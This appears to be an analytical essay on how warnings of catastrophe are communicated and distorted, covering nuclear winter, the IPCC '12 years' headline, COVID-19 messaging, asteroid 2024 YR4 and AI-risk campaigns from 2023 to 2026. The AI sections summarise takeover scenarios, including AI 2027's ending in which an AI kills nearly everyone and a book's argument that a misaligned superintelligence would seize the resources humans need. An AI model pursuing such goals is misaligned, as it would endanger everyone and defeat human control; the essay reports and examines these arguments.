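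Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, said in 2000 that the nuclear winter models had been a great stimulus for him to act. If he remembered correctly, the warning reached one of the few people in the world who could do something about it. But he also had other reasons to want fewer missiles, including a failing economy, so nobody can say how much Sagan's article contributed to the cuts in warheads.

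### What the public now knows about nuclear winter

In January 2023, Paul Ingram of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) surveyed 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. Only 3.2% of the British and 7.5% of the Americans said they had heard of nuclear winter in contemporary media or culture, according to Common Dreams (2023). The figures count only people who had come across the subject recently, so someone who remembered it from school or from the 1980s could truthfully have said no. Ingram called the idea a "lingering cultural memory" in a statement from the University of Cambridge.

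Ingram also tested a very short briefing, described in CSER's *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023). All participants read fictional news reports of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine and said whether they would support nuclear retaliation, but half first spent a minute looking at infographics about nuclear winter. Even in this short briefing, Ingram told participants that scientists disagreed about the scale of the effect.

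In the mildest scenario, nuclear winter killed 225 million people after a war that used about 0.1% of the combined American and Russian arsenals, according to *Public awareness of 'nuclear winter' too low given current risks, argues expert* (2023). Those arsenals total roughly 1,560 megatons, so 0.1% is about 1.6 megatons, or a hundred bombs the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

IFLScience reported that support for retaliation was 16% lower among Americans who saw the infographics and 13% lower among Britons who did. These appear to be relative falls, because fewer than one person in five supported retaliation to begin with. A 16% fall from a starting point of 18%, for example, would lower support by three percentage points, to about 15%. With about 750 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Combining the two countries makes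 chance a less likely explanation, but the evidence is still weak.

The falls were larger among supporters of the governing parties, at 36% for American Democrats and 33% for British Conservatives. These subgroups are small, though, and splitting a sample in enough ways will turn up a striking difference somewhere. The infographics also showed deaths from the explosions themselves, and those deaths alone may have changed minds. ScienceAlert (2023) noted that Ingram's report had not been peer reviewed. The survey is a promising sign that people can take in a warning along with its uncertainty, but a follow-up should show one group only the climate effects and question everyone again a month later.

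### How a range became twelve years

In October 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published a special report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. The IPCC's *Headline Statements* contain two separate claims about 2030. The first is that warming is likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continues at the current rate. The second is that in model pathways that keep warming to 1.5°C or only slightly exceed it, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

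The 45% is the middle of a range. Half the pathways cut emissions by between 40% and 60% by 2030, and a quarter cut them by less than 40%. In most pathways that stay below 2°C, emissions fall by about 25% by 2030. The year is an intermediate point in the pathways, and missing the cuts planned for it means that emissions have to fall faster afterwards.

The *Guardian*'s headline on the day the report came out was *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (Watts, 2018). Another news outlet gave the world "barely 10 years", according to a round-up by Carbon Brief (2018). The following September, the American radio programme The World (2019) called 2030 "the deadline that nature has set". A few months after the report came out, the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change. She later said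 that only a fool would take this literally. Her opponents often left out the condition about addressing climate change when they quoted her.

*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the 12 years to the estimate of when warming would reach 1.5°C, not to the target for 2030 emissions. The likely dates were 12 to 34 years from 2018, and the headline gave only the lower figure.

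Asayama and colleagues describe how a temperature limit became a countdown. Governments first agreed on a limit to warming. Scientists then found that peak temperature rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide emitted, so the limit could be expressed as a carbon budget. Dividing the budget by annual emissions gives the time left. The IPCC's full report estimated that the world could emit another 580 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, or 420 billion for a two-in-three chance. At 42 billion tonnes a year, those budgets would last about 14 and 10 years. There is no room on a countdown clock to explain that the date depends on how much risk people accept.

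The exaggeration also resembles what usually happens to climate reports. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from the IPCC's six main assessments and ten British and American news outlets. The IPCC's summaries for policymakers favoured the severe end of the technical evidence, and newspapers did so more strongly. Both did this mostly by stressing the larger figures within the accepted range. The pattern was similar in left-wing and right-wing papers. The 12-year headline likewise used the earliest date in a range, but it also added the claim that catastrophe would follow.

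### What the deadline achieved

Media coverage of the report faded quickly. The campaign group Media Matters found that most leading American newspapers didn't mention it on their homepages the next morning, and the Columbia Journalism Review found that hard news coverage fell 60% within a day. The 12-year deadline held attention much longer. Asayama and colleagues connect the headlines with school strikes, the civil disobedience group Extinction Rebellion, the American proposal for a Green New Deal, and Britain's declaration of a climate emergency.

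Some of the climate activism that followed the report would have happened anyway. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the report came out, and Extinction Rebellion's founders had started organising by then too. The deadline probably gave these movements a simple slogan for their placards.

Asayama and colleagues argue that the deadline could backfire even on people who take it seriously. Politicians who can't meet it may look for ways to extend it. They might let temperatures pass 1.5°C and promise to bring them down later, or reflect sunlight back into space to hold temperatures steady while emissions continue. Either way, somebody would later have to remove enormous amounts of carbon from the air.

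They also argue that a deadline implies a sudden threshold that doesn't exist. If people expect disaster in 2030 and get another gradually hotter year, they may decide that the scientists raised a false alarm. Others may conclude in 2031 that it's too late to act. In *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, the climate economist Gernot Wagner pointed out that it will never be too late to reduce emissions. Myles Allen, one of the IPCC report's authors, asked campaigners to stop claiming that something globally terrible would happen in 2030.

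Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to challenge the slogan too, since its silence looked like approval. This is reasonable, because the IPCC already has people agree on the exact meaning of "likely" and could also have someone correct headlines.

A warning can still include a date without implying a sudden cutoff. In 2015, the psychologists Timothy Ballard and Stephan Lewandowsky compared two ways of presenting the same climate projection. One gave an uncertain amount of warming by a fixed year, and the other gave a fixed amount of warming by an uncertain year. People who read the second version judged the threat more serious and supported government action more strongly. The IPCC's statement that warming would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 was already close to this form. "We'll pass 1.5 degrees some time between 2030 and 2052 unless we cut emissions" is longer than the headline,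 but short enough for a news bulletin.

### Doomsday dates that have expired

Some climate deadlines have already passed. In 2017, seven prominent figures published an essay in *Nature* called "Three years to safeguard our climate", which warned that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising or stayed level after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) revisited the essay three years later and asked what people were supposed to do now. Global emissions fell in 2020 because of the pandemic, but soon returned to their earlier level.

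A deadline for action can also be repeated as a deadline for the disaster. In June 2018, Thunberg tweeted a report that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. The five years were the time left to stop using fossil fuels, but in 2023 her critics circulated the tweet, which she had deleted, as a failed prediction that everyone would be dead by then.

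Rode and Fischbeck (2019), in *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions*, collected 79 apocalyptic climate forecasts by public figures. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), they found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did. They suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. This is some of the most direct evidence that hedging reduces the reach of a catastrophic warning, but it conflicts with the trial in which careful press releases got about as much coverage as the others.

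It is weaker evidence than the trial, however. A forecast by a former vice president will appear widely online whatever its wording, and politicians hedge less than scientists. Rode and Fischbeck also found their examples through internet searches, which turn up notorious predictions more easily than obscure ones. And if a prediction of the apocalypse came true, nobody would be left to record it, so a list of failed predictions can't show that the next warning is false.

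The list also can't show that expired dates reduced anyone's trust. Weather warnings provide better evidence, because people receive many of them and soon learn which were right. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that tornadoes kill more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. A typical increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people read a forecast and then decided whether to treat roads against ice. More false alarms made them trust the advice somewhat less, but adding the probability of freezing improved their trust and their decisions.

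Climate opinion has been more stable than one would expect from the cry-wolf argument. In both 2018 and 2024, about seven in ten Americans believed that global warming was happening, although the deadline in *Nature* had passed by 2024. Most of them had probably never heard of the deadline. An expired date may do damage mainly when people were already looking for a reason to doubt the source, or when the source's best-known work has the date in its title, as the scenario *AI 2027* does.

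### COVID-19: the curve and the masks

The slogan "Flatten the curve" conveys a mechanism in three words. If everyone catches a disease at once, hospitals run out of beds, and doctors lose patients they could have saved. Suppose 1,000 people in a town each need a bed for ten days, which makes 10,000 days of care. If they fall ill over 50 days, the hospital needs an average of 200 beds. If they fall ill over 100 days, it needs an average of 100. Slowing the disease can therefore save lives even if it doesn't prevent a single infection.

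The chart that went with the slogan improved as people copied it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had published a version in its 2007 guidance on pandemic flu, with a tall curve for an uncontrolled outbreak and a low, wide one for an outbreak that people had slowed. The journalist Rosamund Pearce redrew it for *The Economist* in February 2020. Drew Harris, a public health researcher in Philadelphia, then added a dashed line to show how many patients the health system could treat. Much of the public first saw the chart with that line, which showed at a glance the reason for staying at home. The line brought the chart closer to what epidemiologists meant, although additions to a message usually count as a loss of fidelity.

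Some evidence suggests that understanding the mechanism helped. In March 2020, the psychologist Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans tended to imagine the number of cases rising by a similar amount each day, when it was multiplying. Teaching people to avoid this mistake increased their support for social distancing. A graph's scale also affected how well people understood it. Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans the same data on COVID-19 deaths on one of two scales. With an ordinary scale, 84% answered a basic question about the graph correctly, compared with 41% when each step up the axis meant ten times as many deaths. Neither experiment tested the slogan, so its effect on behaviour is unknown.

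The "flatten the curve" chart didn't show how bad the epidemic would be or how long it would last. Its axes had no numbers, and artists usually drew the dashed line for hospital capacity just above the lower curve, as if a moderate effort would be enough. On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that even the best policy for slowing the epidemic, rather than stopping it, would require about eight times as many intensive care beds as Britain or the United States had. On the same day, the White House launched a campaign called "15 Days to Slow the Spread". It extended the campaign two weeks later, and "two weeks to flatten the curve" became a bitter joke. The chart correctly showed that slowing infections would lower the peak, but the problem was that it gave no duration, and the government supplied one that was far too short.

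Advice about masks went wrong in another way. On 29 February 2020, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" for the general public, then added that masks were in short supply and health workers needed them. The two reasons were hard to reconcile, because the tweet didn't explain why a mask would protect a nurse but not a shopper. Training and closer contact with patients partly explain the difference, but Adams didn't mention them.

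On 3 April, the CDC recommended cloth face coverings for the public. It cited new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus, which was a good reason to change the advice. But that June, Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said officials had given the earlier advice because they were concerned about the supply of masks for health workers. They could have been more candid from the start and said, "Masks may help a bit. We don't have enough, and nurses need them more than you do, so please leave them on the shelf." Some people would still have bought masks, as some did after the official advice.

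The reversal didn't stop people from wearing masks. In Pew Research Center surveys, 65% of Americans said in June 2020 that they had worn one in shops most or all of the time over the previous month, and 85% said so in August. But the share of Americans who trusted the CDC for reliable information about the virus fell from 83% in April to 67% in September, according to KFF, a health research organisation.

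The mask advice can't account for all of that decline. Over the same months, the CDC had trouble with its tests, the president contradicted his own experts, and Republicans lost faith in Fauci far faster than Democrats did, although both parties had received the same advice. In a February 2022 survey of 4,208 Americans by Gillian SteelFisher and colleagues, people with less trust in public health agencies mainly complained that the agencies' recommendations were inconsistent or politically influenced. Officials who conceal the reason for their advice invite both complaints when they change it, because people can't see what new fact caused the change.

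The curve gave a reason and the mask advice hid one, but that may not be why the first succeeded and the second failed. The two messages also asked for different things at different times, and the mask advice turned out to be wrong for most of the public. Experiments in which openness about vaccines preserved trust are better evidence for candour than this comparison.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024 and soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. They estimated it was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) records that the asteroid was the first to trigger a formal threat notice from the International Asteroid Warning Network.

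Astronomers describe asteroid threats to the public using the Torino scale, which combines the probability of a collision and the damage it would do into one whole number.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do damage |
| 1 | A routine discovery with an extremely small chance of a collision |
| 2–4 | Worth astronomers' attention; level 3 means at least a 1% chance of local destruction, level 4 the same chance of regional devastation |
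| 5–7 | A serious but uncertain threat of regional or global devastation |
| 8–10 | A certain collision with local, regional or global effects |

A single level on the Torino scale can cover very different risks. An object with a 1% chance of destroying a city is at level 3, and by the scale's wording, so is one with a 50% chance. The energy of 2024 YR4 was also very uncertain, because its width was estimated at 40 to 90 metres. An asteroid's energy depends on its mass, which grows with the cube of its width, so at the same speed and density a 90-metre object carries about 11 times as much energy as a 40-metre one. The level also doesn't indicate the date of the encounter, although under the official description of level 3, the public should pay attention if it is less than ten years away. That description also includes a useful sentence for reporters, which is that new observations will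 most likely bring the asteroid down to level 0.

NASA's estimates over the next month followed a pattern that looks alarming to anyone who doesn't expect it.

| Date in 2025 | Estimated chance of hitting the Earth | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.3% | 3 |
| 7 February | 2.3% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 |

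The asteroid hadn't changed course. Early observations only narrowed its position in 2032 to a long strip of space that included the Earth. Suppose the strip is a million kilometres long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along it. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1.3%. If better observations cut the strip to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.2% because the Earth takes up more of the strip. If the next observations leave a strip that misses the Earth, the chance drops to zero.

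The rise was therefore not evidence that the danger would keep growing. In this example, there is a 40% chance that the Earth will lie inside the shorter strip, which raises the estimate to 3.2%, and a 60% chance that it won't, which lowers the estimate to zero. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.4 × 3.2%, or 1.3%, the same as the starting estimate. In January, an astronomer could have explained this and warned people that the number might go up for a while but would still probably end at zero.

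The peak impact probability of 3.1%, which Particle.news' *Webb Data Rules Out Lunar Impact by Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) attributes to NASA, meant a 96.9% chance of a miss. Reporters often called the object a "city killer", and the label lasted well after the risk to cities had gone, as in BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Phew! 'City killer' asteroid won't hit our Moon after all* (2026). The label fairly describes the damage from a direct hit, but doesn't indicate the chance of one. ESA also used dramatic language, writing on its website that 2024 YR4 had briefly been the most dangerous asteroid discovered in 20 years.

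After astronomers ruled out a collision with the Earth, the asteroid still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. It then became too faint for telescopes on the ground, so the estimate stayed the same for months. When new data ruled out a Moon impact too, one headline read *Asteroid previously projected to hit the Moon in 2032 will now miss* (Starlust, 2026), although nobody had projected a hit. The article correctly gave the earlier chance as 4.3%, but someone who saw only the headline would think scientists had predicted a collision and got it wrong.

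A warning that fades in this way could lose astronomers some of the public's trust, as false alarms do with weather forecasters. It might also teach people how such estimates change, since this has happened before. In December 2004, astronomers calculated that the asteroid Apophis had a 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth in 2029, but more data soon ruled that out. ScienceAlert (2026) used Apophis to explain that further measurements usually rule out an impact. Nobody seems to have measured whether the public trusted astronomers more or less after either episode.

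In the latest assessment, from March 2026, NASA (2026) used James Webb Space Telescope observations from 18 and 26 February to calculate that 2024 YR4 will pass the Moon at a distance of about 21,200 kilometres. The agency explained that its knowledge of the asteroid's position had become more precise and that the orbit had not shifted. The "will now miss" headline obscured this distinction.

Astronomers will have to give that explanation again. According to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), new surveys should find hundreds of thousands more asteroids that pass near the Earth. Some will have a small chance of hitting it, and for a few that chance will rise before it disappears.

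## Campaigns about AI risk from 2023 to 2026

Nobody can settle the argument about AI risk with better measurements, the way astronomers settled the one about the asteroid 2024 YR4. People who warn about AI have therefore had to seek attention and agreement while experts still dispute the danger. Since 2023 they have tried open letters, a detailed scenario, a book and sponsored videos, and each format kept different parts of the warning.

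| Campaign | What its shortest version kept | What that version left out | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A precise request | Odds and dates | 31,810 signatures |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | The outcome and its priority | Mechanism, odds, date, specific remedy | Over 350 signatories at launch |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A year | Nearly everything else | Read by the US vice president; millions of views for video versions |
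| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | A condition and an outcome | Mechanism, and part of the condition | A bestseller |
| Sponsored videos, 2025–26 | Varies | Varies | 1.6 and 1.8 million views for two of them |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | A modest request | When to slow down, and by how much | Over 1,300 signatures |

The last column counts signatures, copies and views. It doesn't show what anyone understood, or whether a government did anything differently as a result.

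### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of about 600 words, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It proposed that companies and outside experts use the time to agree on safety rules, and that governments impose a pause if the companies didn't act quickly. The risks it cited ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

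The open letter's request for a pause was much more exact than its warning. The letter specified that the pause would not apply to AI development in general. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute repeated this in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which suggests that many people had missed it.

Some people who signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development didn't believe what it said. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory hadn't read all of it. The respondents signed because they thought AI companies were moving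 too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to notice.

This student paper was not peer-reviewed, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. But even a small sample can show that a signature doesn't always mean agreement with the text. A newspaper that reported that thousands of experts wanted a six-month pause would have described the letter's request accurately but misstated the views of at least some of those experts.

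The number of signatures is uncertain too. Struckman and Kupiec put it above 50,000 within two months, but the institute's page lists 31,810, perhaps because the institute removed names it couldn't verify.

No laboratory paused, and six months later the letter's organiser, the physicist Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop companies working towards more powerful models. The letter did succeed as publicity. One signatory told Struckman and Kupiec that it also gave cautious companies some cover to move slowly, but admitted nobody could know whether they would otherwise have moved faster.

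### Twenty-two words

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed this alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the new statement, whereas the pause letter had few signatures from the leading AI companies. According to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and what to do about them. He thought a list of 30 possible measures would dilute the message.

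A hypothetical example shows why a brief statement can attract more signatures than a detailed one. Suppose 70% of a group of 1,000 experts agree that the risk of extinction deserves priority, and 70% would accept each of four further claims, which specify a mechanism, a probability, a date and a remedy. If these opinions are independent, 700 experts will sign the brief statement, but only 168 (0.7⁵, or about 17%) will accept all five claims. The real drop would be smaller, because people who agree on one point tend to agree on others and some will sign a text they only half believe, but each added claim still gives some people a reason to refuse.

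Fast Company noted that the statement's signatories included both Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants companies like OpenAI to stop. The two men would be unlikely to have both signed a statement that proposed a remedy.

The center also wanted to create common knowledge, so that experts who worried in private would learn how many others did. The signatures achieved this directly, because anyone who read the list learned that concern about extinction wasn't confined to a few eccentrics.

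The statement did not explain how AI might cause extinction, so journalists looked elsewhere for an explanation. In *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, Bova (2023) drew on an email Hendrycks had sent to another news outlet, which listed several routes to disaster, including new bioweapons. The other signatories had not endorsed that list. In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Vincent wrote for Australia's public broadcaster that the industry's leaders were "screaming in unison", although they had agreed on one priority and very little else.

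The center itself introduced one distortion in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put the "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had compared how much priority the dangers deserve, but the headline compared how big they are. These are different comparisons, because a person can think a 1% chance of extinction deserves as much effort as a much more likely nuclear war. The audit of health news by Sumner and colleagues likewise found that much of the exaggeration was already in the press releases.

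Two days after the statement came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that the headlines had surprised him. He had signed the statement, but he didn't think AI could cause human extinction. He had read it as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, a risk to take seriously without panic. The headlines about extinction were faithful to the text, which uses the word. Schneier concluded that he should have paid more attention to that word and should stop signing group statements.

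Critics objected to the claim itself. In the Popular Science article *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, some called the statement hype that distracted from existing harms. The AI researcher Andrew Ng responded in a newsletter headed "Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!" and asked for a discussion of realistic risks. A statement that doesn't explain how the harm would happen gives such critics nothing specific to refute, but it also gives them no reason to change their minds.

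In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls in 30 words for a ban on building AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The statement now has 134,015 signatures, according to the institute's website. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement didn't explain how a ban would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. If he is right, the statement should be judged by whether anyone works them out.

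### A scenario known by its year

*AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo led the team that wrote it. In one of its two endings, the companies race ahead and an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, they slow down and people survive.

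The scenario describes a mechanism, a timetable and an alternative, and five research appendices support it. Few warnings about AI are as detailed. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it, and 80,000 Hours refers to video adaptations with millions of views. Nobody has shown that it changed what Vance did or what viewers understood.

Many people know only the title of *AI 2027*, and the year in it was never a confident prediction. When Kokotajlo began writing in early 2024, 2027 was his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning he saw an even chance of it by then. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Rewriting a nearly finished scenario would have taken a lot of work, so they kept the date. Alexander, another co-author, announced it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* with the subtitle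 "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

The authors defended 2027 as the mode, or single most likely year. This can be much earlier than the median. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives these chances for the year AGI arrives:

| Year | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16% | 16% |
| 2028 | 14% | 30% |
| 2029 | 12% | 42% |
| 2030 | 10% | 52% |
| Later or never | 48% | 100% |

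In the forecast, 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but the median is 2030, and there is an 84% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027. A title has room for only one year, and most readers will take whichever year it gives as the forecast.

The confusion became obvious when the authors published a new model at the end of 2025 and newspapers reported a retreat. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an article in the business magazine *Inc.*, began by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. This misstated his confidence and the scenario's date for superintelligence, got the date of the catastrophe wrong by three years, and ignored the ending in which humanity survives. The article then gave 2034 as his new date for superintelligence, so a reader would think he had moved it by seven years.

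AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors in news coverage of the forecasts. Several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median, or with the new model's output. Some also attributed the default date on the project's website to Kokotajlo, though it came from Lifland's assumptions. The forecasters' actual medians for AGI moved much less than this coverage suggested.

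| Forecaster | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 |

A delay of two to four years in nine months is still a real revision, and the project published a further update that April. Some of the coverage was milder than the piece in *Inc.* The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, kept "possible" in the headline and correctly called the original a scenario. The subheading of eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described a "Leading AI Doomsayer" rethinking the date of humanity's end, although the revised dates were for AI milestones.

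The journalists made mistakes, but the way the authors presented their work made this easy. The authors admitted that they hadn't reported their old medians or new most likely year very prominently. In an online discussion, a member of the project also agreed that the project should probably have made its uncertainty clearer at the start, or moved the story to a later year.

The project's next publication, in July 2026, was *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes a slower and more open path to superintelligence. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) had to explain that Plan A is a proposal and not a prediction. Readers could easily make the same mistake with the new title, but it would do less harm, because nobody will accuse the project of a false alarm when 2040 is so far away.

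### The title as the whole argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The title sets no deadline that could pass, and it includes the "if" that summaries of warnings often leave out. It also implies the remedy, that nobody should build it.

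The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* omits part of the condition in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's claim. "It" means superintelligence, and their full claim covers only superintelligence built with methods and knowledge like today's. Someone who hears the title in a conversation about chatbots could think it refers to any advanced AI. The title also has no "could" or "might", but this conveys their confidence faithfully, since they insist that they are not exaggerating. Whether that confidence is justified is a separate question.

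They argue that nobody knows exactly what goals an AI system ends up with, because engineers train it instead of designing it line by line. Training selects for behaviour, and a system can behave as its makers wish for reasons that would lead it to act differently in new circumstances. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who liked energy-rich food but produced people who buy artificial sweeteners. In their view, a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have uses for the energy and matter that humans need, and would be capable enough to take them. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they couldn't learn from this one because the first serious failure would kill everybody.

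The book entered the *New York Times* bestseller list soon after publication, which means many people bought it in the same few weeks. The list doesn't measure how many of them read past the title, and far more people will have heard the title than bought the book.

Reviewers disagreed about whether the argument supports the conclusion. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* found the book readable but its reasoning badly flawed. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier shared some of the authors' worries but thought they relied on a sudden leap in AI abilities without properly arguing for one. If AI improves gradually, people may get warnings and chances to correct mistakes, which makes the claim that "the first failure kills everybody" much harder to defend. William MacAskill, the philosopher who helped found effective altruism, made the related objection that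 the book moved too quickly from an AI system having imperfect goals to its having goals so wrong that it would kill everyone.

These critics understood the book's argument, but it is less clear whether ordinary readers did. The survey at the Harvard event measured how an audience's estimates changed after hearing Soares and a sceptical interviewer, but respondents weren't asked to explain why AI might be dangerous. A reader who can repeat the title but not the step about training has learned the conclusion without the reasoning, and will have little to say to a friend who disagrees. Asking a few hundred buyers to explain the argument in their own words would show how common that is.

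### Speaking plainly

Soares defended blunt warnings in a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He wanted people who privately believe that AI could kill everyone to say so openly, even if they work in policy, where many prefer to talk about cyberattacks or bioterrorism. He argued that listeners often treat extinction as an ordinary serious matter if the speaker does, but learn that it is an embarrassing thing to believe if the speaker is obviously embarrassed. The book's endorsements give him some support, since they include one from Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, who had no reputation to protect among AI campaigners.

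Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, talked to strangers in bars and airports about AI risk. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, he found that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" meant nothing to them, but "I think we might all die" made them ask for more.

Both men are recalling conversations with people who were willing to talk to them. A politician who listens politely may do nothing afterwards, and a stranger on a plane who exclaims at the prospect of death may soon forget it. A useful test would have the same speaker give blunt and cautious versions of the warning to randomly chosen groups, then check a month later who had done anything.

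One argument for hedging is that most prominent people who warn about AI are less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected their estimates of the chance of doom. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, Dario Amodei of Anthropic between 10% and 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton between 10% and 20%. These estimates don't all refer to the same event, since some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Hinton also said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

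If Hinton followed Soares's advice and said exactly what he believes, he might say, "There's perhaps a one in ten chance that this kills us, and nobody really knows," rather than that everyone will die. That sentence is both blunt and hedged, as is Ladish's "might". Much of the dispute over plain speaking is about two separate choices, whether to mention extinction and how sure to sound about it. Soares is persuasive on the first. On the second, people with different beliefs who follow his advice to be honest will sound more or less sure.

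Sounding surer than one is may also reduce trust later. In the vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues, trust fell more after a confident announcement than after an uncertain one when contradictory information followed. The book's prediction is partly protected from this because it has no date, so it won't have failed if nobody has built superintelligence by 2035. But ordinary experience can't support it either, so each year in which AI improves without catastrophe may make it sound less credible.

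Opponents also blame strong language for violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, a senior OpenAI executive blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a blog in the alleged attacker's name had mentioned the book. One alleged attacker can't show how the book affects readers in general, and the book calls for an international treaty, not attacks. The attack is still a reason to state the lawful remedy with every warning, because a listener who hears only that certain companies are about to kill everyone may consider violence.

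Some critics object even to hedged warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. They think the forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate how complicated the real world is. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, told Axios that doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. If they are right, "AI might kill everyone" has the same fault as "AI will kill everyone", because both present speculation as a danger that governments should plan for.

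The newspaper doesn't cite a survey for "most". When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5%. The word "imminent" matters because someone can believe that estimate and also believe there is no imminent danger. Such answers are opinions, as Hinton says, and a campaign that quotes them as measurements deserves the criticism. But the survey makes it hard to call the idea a fringe belief.

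### Buying an audience for video

Letters and books depend on other people to spread them. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, has paid video creators to spread its message. In April 2026, the Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the videos on the group's own YouTube channel had received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator had 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million.

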